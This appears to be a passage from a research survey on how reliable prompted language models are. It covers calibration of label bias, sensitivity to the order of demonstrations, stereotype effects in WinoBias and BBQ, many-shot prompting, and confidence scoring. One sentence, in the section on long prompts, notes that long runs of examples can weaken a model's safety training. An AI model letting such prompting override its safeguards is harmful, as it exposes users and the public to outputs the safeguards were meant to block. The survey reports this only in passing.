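$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x) / p_{\text{cf}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x) / p_{\text{cf}}(y')}$$

Suppose an empty input gets 0.7 for Positive and 0.3 for Negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4.

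| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Review divided by empty input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The answer changes from Positive to Negative because the model gave Positive a lower probability for this review than it gives Positive when there is no review. With two labels, the correction amounts to moving the threshold for answering Positive from 0.5 to $p_{\text{cf}}(\text{Positive})$, which is 0.7 here. For the prompt with "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", the threshold becomes 61.8%, the probability GPT-3 gave that "N/A" is positive.

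Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. These are some of their results with five random sets of four demonstrations, as mean accuracy and standard deviation across the sets:

| Task | GPT-3 size (weights) | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 175 billion | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2.7 billion | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
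| SST-2 (film reviews) | 175 billion | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
| TREC (types of question) | 2.7 billion | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 |
| LAMA (facts) | 175 billion | 62.0 ± 2.4 | 61.8 ± 2.9 |

The correction helped most where the model had done badly. It doesn't always make accuracy steadier, as the TREC row shows. The gain also depends on the choice of empty input. In a test on film reviews with one demonstration, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man."

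### When "N/A" isn't empty

In tasks with two texts, "N/A" can carry a meaning. In QNLI, for example, the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both texts are "N/A", they match perfectly, and a model may well predict that one follows from the other. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found this bias in PaLM 2, so a correction based on "N/A" inputs offsets a bias that real pairs don't produce.

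*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes replacing "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, to detect bias that comes from the subject matter. But random words in the question can still seem related to random words in the answer. When Zhou and colleagues tried this method on QNLI with the small PaLM 2, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 65.6%.

Their own method, batch calibration, uses no empty input. It averages the model's scores over a batch of real, unlabelled test inputs and treats the average as the bias. With two labels, let $s(x) = \log p(\text{Positive} \mid x) - \log p(\text{Negative} \mid x)$. The answer is Positive if

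$$s(x) > \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} s(x^{(i)})$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs in the batch. Say that four reviews get probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55 for Positive. All four are above one half, so the uncorrected answer is Positive each time. Their values of $s$ are 2.20, 1.39, 0.41 and 0.20, with an average of 1.05, so batch calibration labels the first two Positive and the last two Negative.

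The table compares the methods on the small PaLM 2 with one demonstration per class, in percent.

| Task | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.6 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| QNLI (does this answer the question?) | 81.2 | 56.9 | 82.5 |
| MNLI (does this sentence follow?) | 68.5 | 60.1 | 75.1 |
| WiC (same word, same sense?) | 50.7 | 50.6 | 61.1 |
| Average of 13 tasks | 66.2 | 62.4 | 74.4 |

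On the large PaLM 2, contextual calibration raised average accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8%. Batch calibration raised it to 81.1%, although it lowered accuracy on three of the 13 tasks by 2 to 3 points. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for batch calibration to work well.

Batch calibration can also introduce errors. If all four reviews are in fact positive, the correction has made two answers wrong. The method rests on the assumption that a lopsided set of answers means a biased model, but sometimes the inputs themselves are lopsided, as when most of the mail reaching a spam filter is legitimate. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), which mainly covers models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, treats batch calibration as a way to locate a bias, not as a fix to deploy.

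Neither correction can help when a model ranks its inputs in the wrong order. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) points out that existing methods only shift the boundary between labels. Suppose a user has redefined "Positive" to mean a bad review, but the model still gives good reviews a "Positive" score of 0.8 and bad ones 0.3. Moving the threshold can't make the bad reviews score higher than the good ones, as the user needs.

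### Do good orders carry over between models?

An order that works well with one model can work badly with another, so users can't just look up a good one. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four film reviews, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, but 51.6% with the next size down.

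They also ranked the 24 orders for each model and compared the rankings. The correlation between GPT-3 models of 2.7 billion and 175 billion weights was 0.05. This low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the larger model averaged 93.9% on film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If nearly all orders work equally well, their ranking is mostly noise. The drop from 88.7% to 51.6% is harder to attribute to noise. They also found no rule when they looked only at the pattern of labels, such as positive, negative, negative, positive.

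Using a larger model helped with film reviews but didn't solve the problem on every task. The largest GPT-3 averaged 71.2% when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label. Contextual calibration should fix this kind of error, and it raised accuracy a lot in a test with the largest GPT-2, but large differences between orders remained. Order may therefore also affect how well the model separates good reviews from bad ones, which shifting the balance between labels can't repair.

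Lu and colleagues used the lopsided answers to pick better orders without any extra labelled data:

1. Prompt the model with the demonstrations in each order and let it write a new example.
2. Pool these examples and throw away their labels, which may be wrong.
3. Have the model label the pool with each order, and let $p_v$ be the share that gets label $v$.
4. Keep the four orders with the highest entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$.

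Entropy is highest when the labels are evenly spread. With two labels, an even split has an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 95% to 5% has an entropy of 0.20. Choosing example orders with high entropy raised the largest GPT-2's average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. Using the true labels to pick the four best orders would have given 86.1%. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%, since there was little room for improvement.

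Like batch calibration, the method favours balanced answers, so it could mislead on data where one label really is much more common. Trying every order also takes far more computation as demonstrations are added. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders, eight have 40,320, and sixteen have about 21 trillion, so with longer prompts a user can only try a sample.

### Order effects in newer models

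*Order Matters* (2025) also reports that it is hard to find an order that works well everywhere, and that strong demonstrations often give weak results in a poor order. The clearest figures for newer models come from *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models from seven companies. After 25 demonstrations, the models rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

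Wang and colleagues put the same demonstrations in four orders, two of which grouped them by rating. In a separate test, they moved some or all of the demonstrations after the test input, as *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) had also done. The table gives the percentage of sentences whose rating changed at least once. They turned off random sampling except in the last column's test, where they left it on and ran an identical prompt twice.

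| Model | Changed order | Moved demonstrations | Identical prompt, sampling on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 |

Order affected every model, but much less than it affected GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose accuracy swung between 50% and 90%. A changed rating may have moved only slightly, say from "negative" to "very negative", and four orders give each answer several chances to change. The columns also come from different settings, so subtracting the last one from the others wouldn't isolate the effect of order. Wang and colleagues treat the models as deterministic when sampling is off, though hosted models can vary even then.

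Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.5% stands out. Its accuracy fell by 26 points when all the demonstrations came after the sentence it had to rate. It may sometimes have rated the wrong sentence, because 25 labelled ones followed the test sentence. This failure, at least, is easy to avoid by putting the test input last.

Wang and colleagues then looked for remedies, mainly in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Reducing the number of classes from five to two helped the most. It lowered the share of answers that changed from those given with a random order by 47 points for one sorted order and 36 for the other. Replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with neutral identifiers raised accuracy by 6.5 points and lowered the share of changed answers by about 7 points for both sorted orders.

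Contextual calibration did not help with a related problem, in which the numbering was reversed so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative. It lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed answers by 3.3 points. That doesn't show how well it would handle changes in the order of the demonstrations. For those, a user can run several orders and combine the predictions, which lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. This requires several runs per input, but the answer no longer depends on one arbitrary order.

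### Choosing demonstrations that resemble the test input

With a large pool of labelled examples, a user can choose different demonstrations for every test input. A separate model turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between a test input's vector $u$ and an example's vector $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

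$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Software ranks the pool by this number and puts the top few examples in the prompt. For a complaint about a late parcel, the prompt would then include earlier complaints about late parcels and their labels.

Liu and colleagues tried this kind of selection with GPT-3 in 2021. According to Lu and colleagues, the search found relevant examples, and Liu's team concluded that their order then had little or no effect. Lu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but they used a few fixed, randomly chosen demonstrations and had no large pool to search. Both results could be right, because order can't change much when all four demonstrations closely resemble the test input and have the same label.

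Choosing demonstrations similar to the test input also changes the effect of majority label bias. The most frequent label in a random set of demonstrations is a poor guide to the test input's label, but the most frequent label among its closest neighbours is a good guess, and nearest-neighbour classification, a standard method, uses it. A model that copies the majority label would therefore look more accurate with similar demonstrations, without having learned the rule any better. It would fail when the neighbours share the test input's topic but not its label, as when "Not a dull moment" is close to several reviews that complain of dull moments.

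Changing the demonstrations for each question also makes the biases harder to correct. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that each new set of demonstrations needs its own estimate of the bias. With three empty inputs per set, a model has to run four times for each answer instead of once. Batch calibration avoids the extra runs, but it would average the biases of many different prompts.

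For reasoning models, even well-matched demonstrations may do harm, as they did in the tests by Wang, Liang and colleagues.

### One-sided demonstrations and stereotypes

If the examples in a prompt always pair one kind of person with the same kind of answer, the model may treat that pairing as part of the task. Si and colleagues tested this on code-davinci-002 with WinoBias, a dataset of questions about which person a pronoun refers to. In the invented sentence "The mechanic called the nurse because she had left her car at the garage," "she" refers to the nurse, which fits the stereotype that nurses are women. If "she" and "her" become "he" and "his", the answer is still the nurse, but it now contradicts the stereotype. A fair model should be equally accurate on both versions.

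Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. These are the accuracies on the harder sentences, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer:

| Demonstrations | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, in random order | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| Balanced, stereotypical ones last | 89.5 | 76.3 | 13.2 |
| Balanced, counter-stereotypical ones last | 94.2 | 73.2 | 21.0 |
| Only stereotypical | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
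| Only counter-stereotypical | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |

One-sided demonstrations changed GPT-3's gap from 8 points to 51 in one direction or 30 in the other. An older supervised model had a gap of about 27 points, so GPT-3 could be much fairer or much less fair than that model, depending on its prompt.

The order results don't fit recency bias. If GPT-3 had followed the last examples, putting counter-stereotypical ones at the end should have reduced the gap, but it more than doubled it. The correct answers are job titles that differ between sentences, so there is no single label to repeat. Si and colleagues recommend balanced demonstrations in random order. These were clearly best for the harder sentences, but on easier ones, where grammar settles the answer, one-sided demonstrations that were also easy sentences left smaller gaps (0.5 and 1.3 points, compared with 3.7 for balanced demonstrations).

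### What one-sided answers taught GPT-3

Their other test, BBQ, covers nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. An invented question of the same type would be: "A pensioner and a student were in the phone shop. Who needed help with the phone?" The options are the pensioner, the student and "cannot be determined". As written, the question is ambiguous, so the last option is correct. If another sentence said that the student asked for help, the correct answer would be the student.

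BBQ also has a bias score, which measures how far a model's answers lean towards the stereotype when it names a person. A score of 0 means no bias. Each prompt in the table had eight demonstrations, except those in the first row.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, answerable | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 43.2 | 3.7 |
| Balanced | 96.8 | 76.0 | 2.4 |
| Ambiguous only, "cannot be determined" | 99.9 | 13.2 | 0.0 |
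| Ambiguous only, stereotypical answers | 2.6 | 97.3 | 24.7 |
| Ambiguous only, counter-stereotypical answers | 2.5 | 97.0 | 23.6 |

GPT-3 got an excellent bias score in the third row because it had learned to answer "cannot be determined" almost every time, which made it nearly useless on questions that had an answer.

Si and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that GPT-3 picks up biases in its demonstrations. But the rows are almost identical, even though one set of demonstrations is stereotypical and the other counter-stereotypical. If GPT-3 had copied the bias in its demonstrations, the counter-stereotypical set should have pushed the bias score below zero. It seems to have learned from both sets that it must always name someone, and to have relied on stereotypes from pretraining when the question gave no evidence. Adding counter-stereotypical examples to a prompt may therefore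 fail to cancel a stereotype. The prompt also needs examples where the right answer is to name nobody, as in the balanced prompt.

### A fairness instruction and its cost

Si and colleagues also tried to repair the prompt that contained stereotypical answers. With every question, they instructed GPT-3 to treat people equally across all nine characteristics, and to choose the unknown option instead of relying on stereotypes when there wasn't enough information.

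| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ambiguous questions | 2.6 | 96.6 |
| Accuracy, answerable questions | 97.3 | 51.5 |
| Bias score, ambiguous questions | 24.7 | 1.9 |
| Bias score, answerable questions | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The instruction nearly eliminated wrong answers to ambiguous questions, even though all eight demonstrations contradicted it. But GPT-3 now got almost half of the answerable questions wrong. The instruction combines an appeal to fairness with a rule about when not to answer, and the rule alone might have had much the same effect.

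Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the questions people ask. If a share $r$ of them are ambiguous, the instruction raises overall accuracy when

$$96.6\,r + 51.5\,(1 - r) > 2.6\,r + 97.3\,(1 - r)$$

which works out at $r > 0.33$. In a system where only one question in ten is ambiguous, overall accuracy would fall from about 88% to 56%. A developer might still accept that if a stereotyped answer does far more damage than a refusal, for example in screening job applicants.

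In this test, balanced demonstrations worked better than the instruction. They did as well on ambiguous questions and were 24.5 points more accurate on answerable ones. These figures are for one model from 2022, so a developer who adds a fairness instruction to a newer model should measure its accuracy on both kinds of question. A low bias score can mean that the model has stopped answering.

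## Does adding more examples make a model more reliable?

When a prompt has only a few demonstrations, one odd example or an unlucky order can change many answers. A context window of 100,000 tokens has room for thousands of short demonstrations, so each one should matter less. Adding more usually does make a model more reliable when the task is to sort texts into categories. It helps much less dependably on reasoning problems, where some models do best with no demonstrations.

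### From ten demonstrations to thousands

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro very long prompts containing many examples. Scores rose on classification and on tasks with written answers, though using the most examples didn't always produce the best score.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) tested open models with about 7 billion weights on six datasets. In five of them, the model sorts short texts, such as questions to a bank, into 6 to 151 categories. The researchers drew the demonstrations at random, repeated each test with ten draws, and let the model answer only with valid labels. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 50.8 points, and by 36.8 points on average for a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token window.

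Part of the gain is easy to explain. With 151 labels, ten demonstrations leave out at least 141 of them. If all labels are equally common, the chance that a given one appears among $n$ random demonstrations is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{150}{151}\right)^n$$

which is 6% for 10 demonstrations, 49% for 100 and over 99% for 1,000.

Answers also depended less on the order of the demonstrations when there were more of them. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. Order still has some effect, however. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same bank questions and found that accuracy varied by 2% to 3% over ten random orders. Accuracy stopped improving at 50 to 70 demonstrations per category, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in total.

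Bertsch and colleagues found that grouping the demonstrations by label hardly affected accuracy with short prompts, but lowered it by 25.7 points on the 151-label dataset with 1,169 demonstrations. Examples copied from a spreadsheet sorted by category are grouped in this way, so it helps to shuffle them first.

A user might also have drawn different examples altogether. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, call a prompt with $K$ demonstrations stable if two independent draws, which give prompts $P$ and $P'$, nearly always lead to similar output probabilities:

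$$\Pr\big(d(p(\cdot \mid P),\, p(\cdot \mid P')) \le \tau\big) \ge 1 - \xi$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and $\tau$ and $\xi$ are small tolerances. Checking this directly takes many runs, so Wang and Xia estimate a safe $K$ from how well the demonstrations cover the variety of texts in the pool. Their estimates were conservative, at about 1.3 to 2.5 times the number of demonstrations at which accuracy levelled off. But the mathematical guarantee applies only to the coverage of the texts, measured using a separate model's representations of them, and not to the answers.

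### A few similar examples do most of the work

A large random set is more likely than a small one to include close matches for the test input. To see how much this matters, Bertsch and colleagues also picked demonstrations with BM25, a standard search method that scores texts by the words they share. The table gives the best accuracy for two versions of Llama 2. The short context window holds about 4,000 tokens, enough for about 150 bank questions.

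| Dataset | Random, short window | Random, 80,000 tokens | Similar, short window | Similar, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question (50 labels) | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| Requests to an assistant (68) | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Bank questions (77) | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Requests on many topics (151) | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

On three of the four datasets, a short prompt of similar examples beat the best long prompt of random ones. Each test set had only 250 inputs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Choosing similar examples helped less as prompts grew. On the bank questions, selecting examples with BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500.

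In another experiment, Bertsch and colleagues tested whether the model has to combine information across the whole set of demonstrations. They divided the demonstrations into blocks and changed the attention mechanism so that each demonstration could draw only on its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The test input could still draw on all the demonstrations. Llama 2 kept 95% of its usual performance on the bank questions with 50 demonstrations per block, but its performance was close to zero with fewer than ten.

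So a demonstration needs some nearby examples but not distant ones, and most of the benefit seems to come when the model reaches the test input and picks out the relevant examples. This could also explain why grouping examples by label does harm, since the nearby examples then all have the same label.

But adding more similar demonstrations can lower accuracy. Upasani and colleagues got their best result on the bank questions with just 77 similar demonstrations, and accuracy fell when they added more. With random demonstrations, accuracy kept improving for longer, perhaps because the similar sets contained near-duplicates that added little.

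### Getting similar examples at a lower cost

Software can save the model's computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it, because the hidden states of early tokens don't depend on later ones. If the demonstrations change with every test input, the software can reuse little. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, keep most of the prompt fixed. The prompt starts with a large random set of demonstrations, which is processed once, followed by the 20 demonstrations most similar to the test input. In a second version, a clustering method picks the fixed set to cover the main kinds of test input.

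The saving is easy to work out. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so processing $n$ demonstrations from scratch takes work proportional to $n^2$. If only $s$ of them are new, the work is proportional to $s \times n$. Ignoring the test input, the saving is

$$\frac{n^2}{s \times n} = \frac{n}{s}$$

or a factor of 10 for 200 demonstrations with 20 new ones. With 50 demonstrations it is only 2.5. Golchin and colleagues report savings of about ten times and nearly two times.

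In tests on four datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both versions of the mixed prompt matched or beat prompts containing only similar examples. On a dataset about choosing software tools, similar examples alone were no better than no examples, while random examples helped and the mixture helped more.

When the whole pool has only 100 examples, some of them appear twice in the mixed prompt. Agarwal and colleagues had found that repeating examples doesn't necessarily help, but Golchin and colleagues report gains of about 3% to 6% over using the full pool once. Each of these tests had only 150 questions, so the gains are somewhat uncertain.

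### When a few matches aren't enough

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, built a benchmark called ManyICLBench to separate tasks where a few similar examples are enough from tasks that need all of them. To sort the tasks, they removed the tenth of the demonstrations most similar to the test input and recorded the score. Then they put those back, removed the least similar tenth and did the same. The sample learning ratio is

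$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{l} \frac{\text{score without the least similar}}{\text{score without the most similar}}$$

where $l$ runs over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If the two scores are 80 and 64 at every length, the ratio is 1.25, so the model depends on close matches. Classification tasks had high ratios. Mathematics, summarisation and most logic puzzles had ratios near 1, and Zou and colleagues classed them as all-sample tasks.

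They tested 12 models. Here are the average scores of four of them by prompt length in tokens:

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large | Similar-sample | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
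| | All-sample | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | Similar-sample | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| | All-sample | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

Every model improved greatly on similar-sample tasks up to 16,000 tokens, but many did poorly on all-sample tasks by that length. Mistral Nemo had lost 5 points and Phi-3 Medium nearly as much. The larger models in the table maintained their performance at longer lengths, but the scores of two of them then fell sharply.

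With prompts of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B often got stuck repeating the same steps. It also calculated that there are 42 ways to choose two things from nine, though it had correctly answered 36 with shorter prompts. Zou and colleagues suspect the model had too little training on long texts. They ran the largest open models at reduced numerical precision, which may also have contributed.

A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that a task needs every demonstration, because a model that ignored them would have the same ratio. When Zou and colleagues compared fresh demonstrations with repeated ones, the fresh ones added little on some all-sample tasks. The all-sample scores may therefore partly measure whether a model can still solve a problem after a very long stretch of text.

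### What newer models gain

Those 12 models are all from 2024 or earlier. On familiar kinds of classification, strong models have less to learn from a long prompt. Even in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped improving early on Bertsch and colleagues' 151-label dataset, and some of its gain came from giving fewer invalid labels. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved GPT-5-mini by about 4.7%. It improved o3-mini by only 1.8%, with a decline between 64 and 512. A model with extra pretraining for learning from demonstrations gained over 15%, so the demonstrations contained useful information that the other two models missed.

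Results are mixed on reasoning tasks, most of which Zou and colleagues would class as all-sample. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used up to 128 demonstrations with worked solutions. The table gives accuracy for two reasoning models.

| Task | GPT-5.2, 16 demonstrations | GPT-5.2, 128 | Qwen3-14B, 16 | Qwen3-14B, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 89.6 | 91.5 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
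| Geometry | 76.0 | 75.8 | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Detective stories | 80.5 | 85.7 | 76.0 | 72.7 |

Neither model improved on all three tasks, but neither collapsed like Llama 3.1 70B. More recent models can gain a lot from examples when the task is unfamiliar. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on puzzles about the layout of a network of words, with reasoning off or set to low. All three improved substantially with examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32, far fewer than the thousands that fit in a long prompt.

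### How long prompts lower accuracy

Some models make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt, a problem known as the lost-in-the-middle effect. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) still lists it as a limitation of long-context models. Its severity varies by model. Bertsch and colleagues note that the models they used, released after the effect was first reported, were generally good at finding material in the middle.

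Irrelevant text can make a model's answers less consistent. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put 10,000 tokens of nonsense before exam questions, average accuracy often barely changed, but even GPT-5.5 changed its answers to individual questions.

Relevant text can also reduce accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that two ways of lengthening a prompt both raised accuracy at first, but as the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below that of a prompt with no demonstrations. The paper concludes that length alone is enough to cause the drop. This is hard to prove because longer prompts also contain more material that could distract the model, which the paper names as a second cause of errors.

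*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports that prompts with hundreds of demonstrations scored lower than prompts with only a few on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of hard science questions. The longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format, even though demonstrations are normally good at showing the format. A short written summary of the demonstrations' lessons worked better than the long prompt, but no better than a few demonstrations.

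Long runs of examples can also weaken a model's safety training.

### Why worked solutions can hurt strong models

For models that already reason step by step, worked examples may do little more than show how to format the answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that a scoring fault had hidden this. Popular testing software took the last number in a reply as the answer to a GSM8K problem. Without examples, models often put the answer in a marked box instead, and the software could miss it. Examples raised scores partly by getting models to write answers in a format the software could read.

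After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, eight demonstrations did no better than zero-shot prompts for most strong models, regardless of how the demonstrations were chosen. Demonstrations that used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max were generally better than ordinary ones but rarely beat zero-shot prompts. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models mostly ignored them. Weaker and older models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, gained accuracy from demonstrations even with the corrected scoring.

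Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that demonstrations could hurt performance. They gave the same problems to three models, including Mathstral 7B, which is specially trained in mathematics. Format errors should have little effect on the scores outside the table's first column, because those scores come either from asking the model to restate its final answer or from a zero-shot baseline.

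| Model | Eight GSM8K solutions, answer found by a fixed rule | Eight GSM8K solutions | Eight of the model's own solutions | Problem only | Problem and "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 73.0 | 73.0 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.9 | 86.4 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 67.3 | 81.4 |

Giving Mathstral solutions from GSM8K as examples lowered its accuracy by 11 points compared with giving it only the problem. When the examples used solutions Mathstral had written itself, it scored slightly higher than with the problem alone. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from making the model imitate an unfamiliar style. Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, needed some prompting to reason well, but a short instruction was enough.

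Pushkin and colleagues describe Mathstral as specialised for reasoning, but none of the three models is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. Wang, Liang and colleagues did test reasoning models, and demonstrations lowered these models' accuracy too, even though the example solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and some of the models had trained on its output. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points with one demonstration and by 4 to 8 with three.

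Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of mistake. In the first, the model treats two similar problems as the same and copies steps from one to the other. In their example, which asks for an arrangement of the digits 1 to 8 that is divisible by 22, the model copied from the demonstration the idea that two groups of four digits should each add up to 18. This is a poor example, because that step is correct if the number uses each digit once. The digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. It must also be a multiple of 11 and can't be as large as 22, so it must be zero.

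The example of the second mistake, failing to adapt a useful method, is more convincing. The demonstration listed neighbouring pairs to rule them out. In the test problem, no three chosen chairs could be in a row, but the model wrongly ruled out any two in a row.

To avoid both mistakes, researchers had models compare the demonstration problem with the new one, note which methods might carry over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration. With this method, GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 48%, up from 34% when it answered directly.

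Chung and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since Qwen3-14B improved on geometry with more worked solutions. But their tests started at 16 demonstrations, so they don't show whether 128 work better than none. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, and the same study found that choosing similar problems, as Wang and colleagues had done, gave lower accuracy on reasoning tasks than choosing dissimilar ones.

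The models seemed to use the solutions in long prompts. Chung and colleagues replaced the solution in every demonstration with a copy of the first demonstration's solution, but left the questions and final answers unchanged. This did no harm with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score by 2.5 points.

The order of the demonstrations also mattered more as prompts got longer, the opposite of what happens in classification. Chung and colleagues therefore arranged the solutions so that the topic changed gradually. With 64 demonstrations, this ordering raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 the gain was only 0.2 points.

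## Can a prompted model's confidence be trusted?

Better or more examples never remove every error, so users also need to know which answers to check. A confidence score can help if it matches how often the model is right. In 2022, GPT-3's scores were good at separating better answers from worse ones, but they were often too high. Some of the strongest models of 2026 still often give scores that are too high.

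### Measuring confidence calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so testers sort them into bins, typically ten, and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

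where $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins, $n$ is the number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70% are right, and 40 with confidence 0.5, of which 50% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

Grouping answers into bins by confidence can hide calibration errors. Suppose 100 answers with confidence 0.81 are 91% right and another 100 with confidence 0.89 are 79% right. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured error is zero, although each group is off by 0.10. Narrower bins avoid this but hold fewer answers, so chance alone can create a gap between confidence and accuracy. With ten answers at confidence 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 0.10 on average.

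The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example it is 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. The model in the example is right 62% of the time overall, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.62, its ECE would be zero. But those scores wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the original scores in the example give 0.60.

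### Three ways to get a confidence score

The first is to use the model's own probabilities. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so Si and colleagues take a root that corrects for length:

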